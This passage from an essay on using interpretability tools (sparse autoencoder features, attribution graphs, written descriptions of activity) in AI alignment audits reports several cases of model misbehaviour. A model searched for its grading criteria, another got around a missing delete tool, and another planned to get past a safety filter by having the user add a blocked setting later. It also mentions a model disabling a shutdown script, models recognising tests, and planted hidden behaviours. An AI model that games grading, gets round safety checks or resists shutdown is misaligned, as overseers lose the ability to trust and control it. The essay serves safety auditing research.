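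The descriptions suggested that the model had taken small cues as signs that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This is probably the clearest benefit of internal tools in the Opus 4.6 audit, because the finding pointed to something Anthropic could fix, and the faulty examples independently confirmed it. A search of the training data for mismatched languages might also have found them, but the descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look.

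### Internal methods in later audits

Claude Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic chose not to release generally. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model, published in April 2026, lists the methods researchers used to examine its internals: sparse autoencoder features, directions for emotions and personality traits, steering, and written descriptions of internal activity. The list omits attribution graphs, which were on the equivalent list for Opus 4.6. However, the researchers sometimes used gradients to estimate which features mattered to an output, a simpler method that gives part of the information an attribution graph would.

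They also used features to screen training sessions in bulk, which would be difficult with a method that explains one prompt at a time. They chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged sessions in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged sessions and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

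In one flagged session, the model searched the file system for its grading criteria while a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool to delete files, so it emptied some instead, while a feature for guilt was active. This was a valid solution to the task, but the researchers worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that this screening revealed.

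A feature's label can mislead an auditor. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model then planned a version in which the user would add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, which might suggest that the model knew it was doing wrong, but written descriptions of its activity presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as representing the act of getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong.

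When researchers steered a model by changing the strength of features related to forbidden actions, destructive behaviour became more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. Anthropic suggests that such features can stop the model by making it more aware that an action is forbidden. A developer who weakened every feature with an alarming label could therefore make a model more dangerous.

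Internal tools may be most useful when a model can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of conversations, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. The drop in mentions therefore doesn't show that the model had become worse at recognising tests.

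Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their written descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was being tested than when it was dealing with real users, and less often when they made a test more realistic. They can't check the descriptions against what the model represents, but one would expect these differences if the descriptions reflected real recognition of tests. Anthropic also suppressed representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the example that Nanda's team uses to support proxy tasks.

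Auditors now seem to turn first to features and written descriptions, which are quicker to apply to many conversations, and to use attribution graphs when they need to know what caused a particular output. The 492 case shows why the cause can still matter. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still listed attribution graphs among the independent methods they use to check a written description.

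By September, internal analysis had a smaller role in the published audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 devotes about four pages to it, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview, and places it under a heading about the reliability of the alignment assessment. The alignment findings in the card's summary come from behavioural tests, monitoring of real use and outside testers.

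OpenAI has also studied its models' internals, though for research rather than in an audit before release. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes models that misbehave widely after training on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, and reports that a feature for a "misaligned persona" controls this effect. When Google DeepMind investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro's disabling of a shutdown script, it didn't look inside the model.

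Neither the Opus 4.6 nor the Mythos Preview list of methods includes a circuit from a toy task. The closest connection is sparse autoencoders, which draw partly on toy work on superposition. The features for numbers ending in 91 and 92 resemble the last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic found the Haiku features by studying that large model directly. A researcher who knew only the Clock circuit for modular addition would have had no particular reason to suspect that the model had solved the problem before calling the tool.

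### Planted faults and published cases

Success in an auditing game may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model further, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that such changes are geometrically concentrated, so keeping only the strongest direction of change in the weights helps to isolate a planted behaviour. A goal that develops gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely. An auditor may also have no earlier version of the model without the fault to use for comparison.

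Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data of some of their test models, up to 90% of the total. They still describe their tests as simplified and narrow. Faults such as the misreported tool result and the replies in Russian are more realistic because nobody planted them. Researchers can confirm these faults and may find a likely cause, but they have no known answer to check their account of the mechanism against.

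Companies also choose which investigations to publish, so readers can't tell from a series of successful cases how often the same tools found nothing, or led researchers to an explanation they never realized was wrong. Lindsey's team estimated how often its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight. An outside auditor would learn more from a similar figure for investigations during audits, including those that failed, than from another successful example.

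Explaining one incident also does not show that the model is sound. The graph for the number 491 covers one step in one conversation, but the fault occurred across many tool results, and some of those cases may have had other causes. The investigators also knew which output to examine because a behavioural test had already exposed it. They would lack that starting point for a hidden behaviour that no test provokes, although screening with features could sometimes supply one.

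The model that researchers examine may also differ from the one people use. Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on a version of the model from partway through its training, and checked that it still worked on other versions. The oracle also came from an early version, and its descriptions remained useful on later ones. But the studies of Mythos Preview's internals used various early versions, and Anthropic cautions that the behaviour they illustrate may not fully represent the final model.
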